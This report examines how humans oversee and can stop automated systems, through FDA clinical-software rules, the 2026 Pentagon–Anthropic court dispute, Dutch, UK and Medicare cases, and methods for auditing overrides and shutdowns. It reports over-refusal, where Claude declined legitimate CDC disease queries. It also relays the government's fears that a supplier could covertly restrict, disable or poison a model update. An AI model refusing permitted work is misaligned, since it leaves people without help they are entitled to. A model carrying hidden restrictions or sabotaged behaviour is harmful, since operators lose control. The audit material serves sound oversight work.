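Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes two categories of software, device and non-device. The supplier of a device may need the FDA's clearance before selling it, and the FDA can order a recall if the device is likely to cause serious harm or death. The FDA has neither power over non-device software, and only the hospital and the supplier can stop it.

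Medica's head-scan software would fail the first condition because it reads images. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and facts about the patient that led to the suggestion could meet all four conditions.

Sepsis alerts are harder to classify because a nurse may see the reasons for an alert but have no time to weigh them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition. The 2026 version considers time pressure under the fourth condition instead, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the advice independently. The FDA published that version on 6 January and replaced it with a new issue on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and one passage of the guidance still contains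 the old rule, perhaps by oversight.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's approach to this software has not changed in substance. The agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so the supplier of an alert that gives a doctor two hours to respond must guess whether that decision qualifies. The guidance covers only software for professionals, not chatbots that advise patients directly.

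The FDA's fourth condition is that a doctor can review the software's advice. Software that doesn't show its reasons would fail this condition, but software that meets it can still do little to reduce automation bias. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists could see every image, and many still followed wrong suggestions. A hospital that buys an exempt tool should therefore expect to do the monitoring that it might otherwise leave to the regulator.

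### The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon

European law treats a provider's ability to disable its system as a protection, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) treated it as a threat. The department's dispute with Anthropic produced the fullest public record so far of what an AI supplier can do to a model after delivery.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits. In early March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the defence department's supply chain, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within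 180 days.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic could restrict Claude. Training makes the model less likely to carry out certain requests. In the commercial version, safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy. The department used a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitor only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. The ban on the two military uses was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

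The court found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed Claude model or read the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it.

However, a supplier can restrict a customer without a remote switch. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency still had access to Claude, but its staff could not get answers to some legitimate questions about disease until Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

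The department argued that it could not let a supplier hold power over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that company leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit, and that an executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in one operation. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government argued that Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto" and might build in restrictions that officials did not know about (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations."

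Anthropic argued that it had set two limits openly and had no way to interfere. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Before the designation, it told the department that it did not object to the operation Michael mentioned. Its lawyer said at the hearing that it could not alter its tools without the military's permission. Anthropic also argued that the government could buy another model if Claude did not suit it, and said it had offered to help with the change.

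The department's argument changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second statement, a week later, dealt only with updates, and the government's later briefs focused on the danger of a "poisoned" new version.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one of the designations. It was made under a law about adversaries that may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this. She noted that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the risk was not unique to Anthropic. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

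A separate case in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, concerned the second law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's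 warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

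This latest ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The California ruling against the other designation also stands for now.

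The judges disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Neither court found that Anthropic could switch off a model already running on the department's systems, and both accepted that Anthropic decides what goes into the next model. The department can test a new version and refuse it, as Duke's committee can refuse an algorithm. But testers find only the faults they look for, and a customer that keeps refusing updates is left with an ageing model.

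These findings apply to a copy that the supplier cannot reach. A city that uses a chatbot on its supplier's servers has no such protection, since the supplier can change or stop the model for everyone overnight. Such a customer can ask for notice of changes, the right to keep the previous version for a time, and a list of the grounds on which the supplier may cut off service. It also needs a fallback, since even the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon could also threaten to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply the model on its terms, which a hospital cannot do to its software company.

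### Three systems that fell to outside pressure in 2020

Unlike the Pentagon, which was a customer, a visa applicant or benefit claimant has no contract with the supplier and no access to the settings. In 2020 people in that position helped to stop three government systems, and their methods affected how much they won.

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red, based partly on nationality. Officials made the final decision, but they examined red applications more closely. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, asked the High Court to review the tool. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. If red ratings led officials to refuse more people from one country, those refusals became evidence for rating later applicants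 from that country red.

The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court could hear the case. It said it would redesign the process and not use nationality in the meantime, but it did not accept that the tool was unlawful.

For applicants this was faster than waiting for a judgment. It also meant that no judge ruled on whether a department may rate people in this way, so the outcome did not bind the Home Office or anyone else. Privacy International therefore had no ruling from the visa case to cite when it complained about IPIC, the department's tool for prioritising immigration cases.

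**The Dutch SyRI judgment.** Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and other claimants took the Dutch state to court over SyRI (System Risk Indication) and got a ruling. SyRI let public bodies combine records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits to find people who might be committing fraud. A match led to a "risk report", which marked somebody as worth investigating.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had argued that a risk report had no legal consequences of its own, because officials still had to investigate. The court accepted that but found that a report significantly affected a person's private life. The EU's Court of Justice later applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA's credit scores.

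The judges could not check whether SyRI picked the right people, because the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret. They held that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but that the law was too opaque and had too few safeguards to justify such an intrusion. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

An outside body can therefore stop a system without proving that its advice is wrong, if the law makes the user justify it. In the Anthropic appeal, too, the side that could not see inside the model won. But the Dutch judges tested a government's claim that it could be trusted, while the majority in Washington largely deferred to such a claim. A court's power over a system depends partly on which side uncertainty counts against.

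Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had outsiders looking at its work from the beginning. The summer exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then gave most schools a spread of grades based largely on their past results, and used the ranking to assign them. A strong pupil could therefore miss the top grade if nobody at the school had earned it recently. Teachers' grades counted for more in small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools tended to benefit because they have more small classes.

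Ofqual's external advisory group could comment on this method but not change it. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts, but they did not join because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the society thought would stop them from speaking publicly about the algorithm. Advisers have very little influence over a regulator if they can neither order changes nor object publicly.

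When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and some prepared legal action. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way and let each pupil keep the higher of the awarded and predicted grades.

They could move that quickly because the teachers' predictions already provided a fallback for every pupil. The fallback was imperfect, since the share of A-levels at grade A or A* rose from about a quarter the year before to nearly two-fifths, and universities had to find room for students they had just turned away. If the advisers had been able to block the algorithm in the spring or early summer, Ofqual would have had time to look for a better way to moderate the teachers' grades.

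### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In the exam case, teachers had the most relevant knowledge but could not reject the algorithm's grade. Doctors are in a similar position in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot that began in January 2026 in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The pilot covers six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

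The government-run part of Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring approval first. Under WISeR, private companies use AI and other software to review requests for certain services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient or go ahead without it, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

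Within the company, a licensed clinician must make any decision to recommend against payment. This clinician is the operator in WISeR and can override the software. The treating doctor, who has examined the patient, can't override it but can send more evidence, resubmit the request and ask to talk to the reviewer. If Medicare refuses to pay for treatment already given, the doctor or the patient can appeal. Each of these steps concerns only one patient. A doctor who sees many bad refusals still can't suspend the software or opt out of the review.

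Medicare also pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. If, hypothetically, the share were 15% and an operation cost $20,000, the company would earn $3,000 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. Even if the clinician who reviews the case is conscientious, the company chooses the software, sets the workload and decides how many minutes each case gets.

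The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs Medicare, can remove a company that performs badly, and can change the pilot or end it before its planned finish in December 2031. The law on such pilots also requires the health secretary to change or end a pilot unless it is expected to improve care without raising spending, or to save money without making care worse. Whether this duty applies depends on how the government measures care. The saving from a refused operation appears immediately, but if the operation was necessary, the harm may take months to show in the patient's records.

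Congress can stop the pilot by changing the law or withholding the money. In September 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives voted to block its funding, but the measure did not become law in time, and the pilot started as planned.

Courts have less power to intervene here than they had in The Hague. The statute that created these pilots bars judges from reviewing which ones the government selects, how it designs them and whether it ends them. A patient can still challenge a refusal through Medicare's appeals process and eventually in court, but winning would reverse only that refusal and leave the software running. A doctor who wants WISeR suspended has to persuade CMS or Congress. The most useful evidence would be a count of refusals that later turned out to be wrong, but CMS and the companies hold most of the records needed to produce one.

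## How to test whether a power on paper works in practice

An auditor with access to an organisation's records and staff can obtain evidence that doctors dealing with WISeR cannot. The auditor can read job descriptions, time a rehearsed shutdown, or insert a wrong recommendation into an operator's work and see how the operator responds. Reading documents takes the least effort, but a job centre whose managers forbid overrides can still show the auditor a manual that allows them.

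### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, gives EU institutions 39 boxes to tick. The EDPS intends it for finding gaps in oversight, not for proving legal compliance.

The EDPS wants each operator's task description to state that the operator may override the system, and it wants the organisation to record and analyse every override. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. When a decision has legal effects or could seriously affect someone, more than one person should review it independently. A written tie-breaker procedure should settle disagreements between reviewers, or between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence.

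Operators should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a fault that affects many cases. This goes further than the head-scan example, where the radiologist could only escalate. The EDPS also recommends regularly planting anomalies to see how accurately and quickly operators respond, and auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%.

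An auditor can measure part of each item, but has to take people's word for the rest.

| Checklist item | What an auditor can measure | What people can only attest |
|---|---|---|
| Right to override in the task description | Whether the text includes it; how many operators know about it | That managers accept overrides |
| Authority to halt the system without reprisal | Time from signal to stop in a drill; later appraisals of people who used the authority | That nobody keeps quiet out of fear |
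| Workload limit | Cases and minutes per operator | That operators feel free to stop at the limit |
| Tie-breaker | Disagreements referred, time taken, who prevailed | That reviewers formed their views independently |
| Record of every override | Share of test overrides that appear in the log | That staff do not work around the system |
| Planted anomalies | Share caught, sound cases rejected, response time | That staff did not know about the test |

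An anonymous survey can put a number on the last column, but it still measures what people are willing to report.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. One sample checklist item is whether the system has a stop button, and an auditor could tick that item without anyone pressing the button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed bad outputs and corrected them properly. Experiments give better evidence, but they require specialists, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where the checklist's results are unclear.

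It would be safer to choose what to test by how much harm a failure could do than by how clear the paperwork is, because clear paperwork can be misleading. Polish job centres, for example, could have ticked the box for authority to override because advisers formally had it. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available. The organisation should therefore set the pass mark before the test.

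### A template and a hiring case

Before an auditor can test a power, the organisation has to establish who holds it. Gaube and colleagues provide a template. The first part covers the task and its risks, the software's known weaknesses, and how much discretion its users have. The second describes the purpose, tools, staff and organisation of each layer of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance). The third sets out what the overseers in each layer monitor, how they assess risk and make decisions, and what actions they can take.

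Gaube and colleagues tried the template on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery, medical diagnosis and hiring. In the hiring case, an AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores.

A hiring manager receives warnings about sound quality and transcription errors. The manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently. A technician monitors results across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the scoring, but the hiring manager can't.

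When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, they found a risk that responsibility would be unclearly divided between two designated overseers. They do not say which two, but it could happen with the technician and the compliance officer, because both have discretion and neither has to act first. The technician might see scores falling for one group, warn the compliance officer and wait, while the compliance officer assumes that the technician would have stopped the scoring if the problem were serious.

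Adding a second person with the power to stop a system can make a stop less likely. Suppose a technician with sole responsibility would act on a real problem 80% of the time. If sharing the responsibility reduces each person's chance of acting to 50%, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 75%. The organisation could prevent this by naming who must act, at what measurement and by when. An auditor can check by asking each person separately who has to stop the system if a fairness measure crosses its limit. If each names the other, neither expects to act, and the power does not work in practice.

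The hiring case is hypothetical, and members of the research team filled in the template themselves. An employer might miss the same gap in its own procedures, particularly if one manager fills in the template alone. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers required people who knew the job, the technology and the rules.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. This could mean that the recommendations are good or that officers seldom question them. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, makes the same point about systems with almost no overrides.

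The table compares two invented offices, each of which handles 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office with good advice | Office with inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff reject | 16 | 15 |
| Right recommendations that staff reject | 4 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides later shown right | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong recommendations that staff follow | 4 | 85 |

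The two offices have the same override rate, and overriding does more good than harm in both, so following up the overrides hardly helps to distinguish them. They differ in the errors that nobody challenged, so an auditor also has to check recommendations that staff accepted. In a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations from each office, on average fewer than one would be wrong in the first office and about nine in the second.

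However, sampling works only if someone can establish the right answer, which is impossible for many bail decisions. The EDPS points out that reviewers usually reach a sampled case after the decision has taken effect, and that people whose cases are not selected get no protection. A sample can also miss rare faults. If ten of 5,000 decisions contain a fault, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of them. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

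Override rates by operator are useful only if the auditor also separates them by type of case. Suppose two operators each override 2% of routine recommendations and 20% of borderline ones. If borderline cases make up a tenth of the first operator's work and half of the second's, their overall rates are 3.8% and 11%. A manager who saw only those totals might reprimand one of them, even though both override each type of case at the same rate.

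Time records can show that careful review was impossible. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the extreme example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. The EDPS checklist includes operators' average reaction time, but an average can mislead. An operator who spends ten minutes on each of five cases and ten seconds on each of the other 95 averages about 40 seconds. The auditor should look at the spread of times and at whether operators spent longer on the harder cases.

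### What a planted error can measure

A planted error is a wrong recommendation that the auditor deliberately puts among an operator's ordinary cases. Because the auditor knows the right answer in advance, planted errors avoid the main difficulty with real cases. If staff in the two invented offices caught planted errors as often as real ones, they would catch about 16 out of 20 in the first office and three out of 20 in the second.

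Most results are less clear. Suppose an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. With p = 0.6, n = 20 and z = 1.96, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the operator's underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The operator's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The operator may therefore miss three errors in five or only about one in five, and one drill is not enough to tell which. This operator would fail if the pass mark were 70%, but someone with a true rate of 70% would also catch 12 or fewer errors, a failing score, in about 23% of drills.

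Reducing the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 90 planted errors per operator, or nearly two years at one a week. An organisation can learn about a team sooner by combining results. If ten operators together catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to 53% to 67%, although it describes the team's average and not any one member.

The auditor also needs to include sound recommendations and count how many of these the operators reject. Otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Some errors are hard to plant because people disagree about what counts as one. Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness can conflict, so the organisation must choose a definition before it can test whether staff notice unfair advice.

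A poor score on a test with planted errors does not explain why staff missed them. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically identified supposed overpayments of welfare benefits and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. Planted errors could have exposed the lack of checking, but more training would not have removed the targets.

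### When staff expect a test

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. Threat Image Projection inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners immediately afterwards whether they caught the fake. Managers use the results to identify weak screeners. However, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fakes sometimes look unrealistic. Screeners might therefore learn to recognise fakes without getting better at finding real threats.

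Even realistic planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. People tend to miss targets that seldom appear, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 test displays that all contained a T into 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

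Adding the test displays had raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. Further experiments suggested that students improved because targets seemed more common, and not merely because they received feedback. In an office where 1% of recommendations are wrong, adding 20 planted errors to 400 cases raises the error rate to nearly 6%. Staff may be much more alert during the drill than usual, so it would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

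Becker and colleagues also had students search for two letters and varied how often each appeared in the test displays. The benefit was greater for the letter that appeared more often. An auditor who plants only wrong addresses may therefore train staff to spot wrong addresses, but not missing records like those behind Allegheny's faulty scores. Letters on a screen are much simpler than case files, so the size of the effect could differ in an office.

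An organisation can limit the distortion by planting a few errors throughout the year and basing them on different kinds of past mistake. It can also compare the share of planted errors that staff catch with the share of real ones they catch in the sampled decisions. If staff catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or too easy to recognise as a drill. A sudden rise in overrides of ordinary cases during drill weeks would be another warning sign.

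The test should not harm real people. The EDPS limits planted anomalies to situations where they will not affect individuals or impair operators' work. An agency could use a fictional claimant or intercept the decision before it takes effect.

### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

In the Netherlands, tests like these can help decide whether an organisation is using software lawfully. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, and human involvement takes a decision outside that restriction only if the involvement is meaningful. The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on meaningful involvement on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The guidance covers people, technology, process and governance, and includes override rates among the measures organisations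 should monitor.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) describes the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. It recommends "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether staff notice. Staff could also decide some cases without the algorithm, which would show whether they can still do the work unaided. Where an algorithm selects people for investigation, the organisation could add randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select, so that staff cannot assume everyone they see is suspect.

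The draft also warns that staff can become less willing to question an algorithm when their work is monitored. In the Polish job centres it discusses elsewhere, for example, a handbook told employees that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct results "because the Ministry will check it". Auditors need such a log to study overrides, but it may also be one reason staff make so few.

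The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants organisations to assess the quality of reviews without punishing staff for mistakes. An organisation could make this more credible by recording accepted advice in as much detail as overridden advice and following up a random sample of both. Staff would then be as likely to have to explain accepting bad advice as rejecting good advice.

The authority has begun to press for tests of systems in use. On 8 August 2025, it urgently asked the Dutch tax service for a plan to test its automated selection tools against the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions and other rules (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

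### Rehearsing a suspension

Some organisations may never have had to suspend their system, so an auditor has no record of a suspension to examine. A drill can provide one, and would meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' demand that an organisation has used or tested its way of stopping the system. The auditor introduces a fault into a test copy of the system and times each step until the advice stops reaching staff. The table gives an invented example from a welfare office.

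| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The test system starts giving wrong advice |
| 9:40 | A caseworker reports it |
| 13:10 | The supervisor reads the report |
| 13:30 | The supervisor orders a stop |
| 13:45 | Technical staff switch the system off |
| 16:00 | The last team stops using saved scores |

Stopping the system took seven hours from the first wrong advice. A faster switch would have saved at most 15 minutes, while a deputy who read reports in the supervisor's absence could have saved three and a half hours. Stored scores added another two and a quarter hours after the system was off. An auditor who tested only the switch would have missed both of these delays.

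The drill also has to start with the fault rather than an instruction to stop, or it will not test whether anyone notices it. Afterwards, the auditor can ask staff in several teams whether the system is on or off.

The fallback of working without the system needs its own test. Suppose the office handles 200 cases a day with the system but only 120 without it. After one day the backlog is 80 cases, which overtime may clear, but after five working days it is 400. A half-day drill would make this fallback look adequate. The auditor should also check how accurately staff handled cases by hand, since people who have relied on a score for years may be out of practice at working without one.

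Protection from reprisal is much harder to test. An auditor can check how people who stopped the system in good faith were treated over the following year, including in their appraisals, shifts and contract renewals. But if only two people have done so, their experience proves little, and if nobody has, the promise of protection is untested. A drill does not help much, because managers know that a rehearsed stop will do them no harm.

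The organisation should repeat the drill when the system or its staff change. The EDPS asks organisations to reassess human oversight with every system update, because new logic can make earlier training obsolete.

### What happened after reviewers objected

To test release approval, an auditor can count how many proposals the reviewers changed, delayed or refused. Refusals alone are a poor measure. Suppose two committees each review 40 proposals, object to 12 and refuse one of those 12. In the first organisation, sponsors change eight of the remaining 11 to meet the objections and delay three until they have better evidence. In the second, all 11 go ahead unchanged. Both committees have refused one proposal, but the second can usually only advise.

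The auditor should start with the reviewers' objections and trace what happened to each. A change to the proposal counts as evidence that the power works only if it dealt with the reviewers' concern, and a delay counts only if someone used the time to obtain the evidence they wanted. The auditor should also record refusals that a senior manager reversed, with the reasons, and proposals that sponsors withdrew before a decision. A committee known to be strict may refuse very little because teams no longer bring it weak proposals.

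A record with no refusals is also weak evidence when a committee has reviewed few proposals. A committee that refuses one in ten proposals on average has about a 12% chance of refusing none of the next 20. A refusal count would be more informative for Duke's committee, which had 52 algorithms.

Override records should reach the release committee too. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS considers it unfit for use until someone fixes the underlying problem. A committee that sees only the developer's test results could approve a new version without knowing that staff had spent months correcting the old one.

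An auditor could also plant an error in a proposal, for example by submitting test results for patients whose records the developer had used to train the model. This would show whether the committee reads the evidence closely, but it would take up expert reviewers' time, so an organisation could do it only occasionally. It would also leave out the pressure of a real launch, because reviewers may find it easy to refuse a fictional tool that no manager has paid for.
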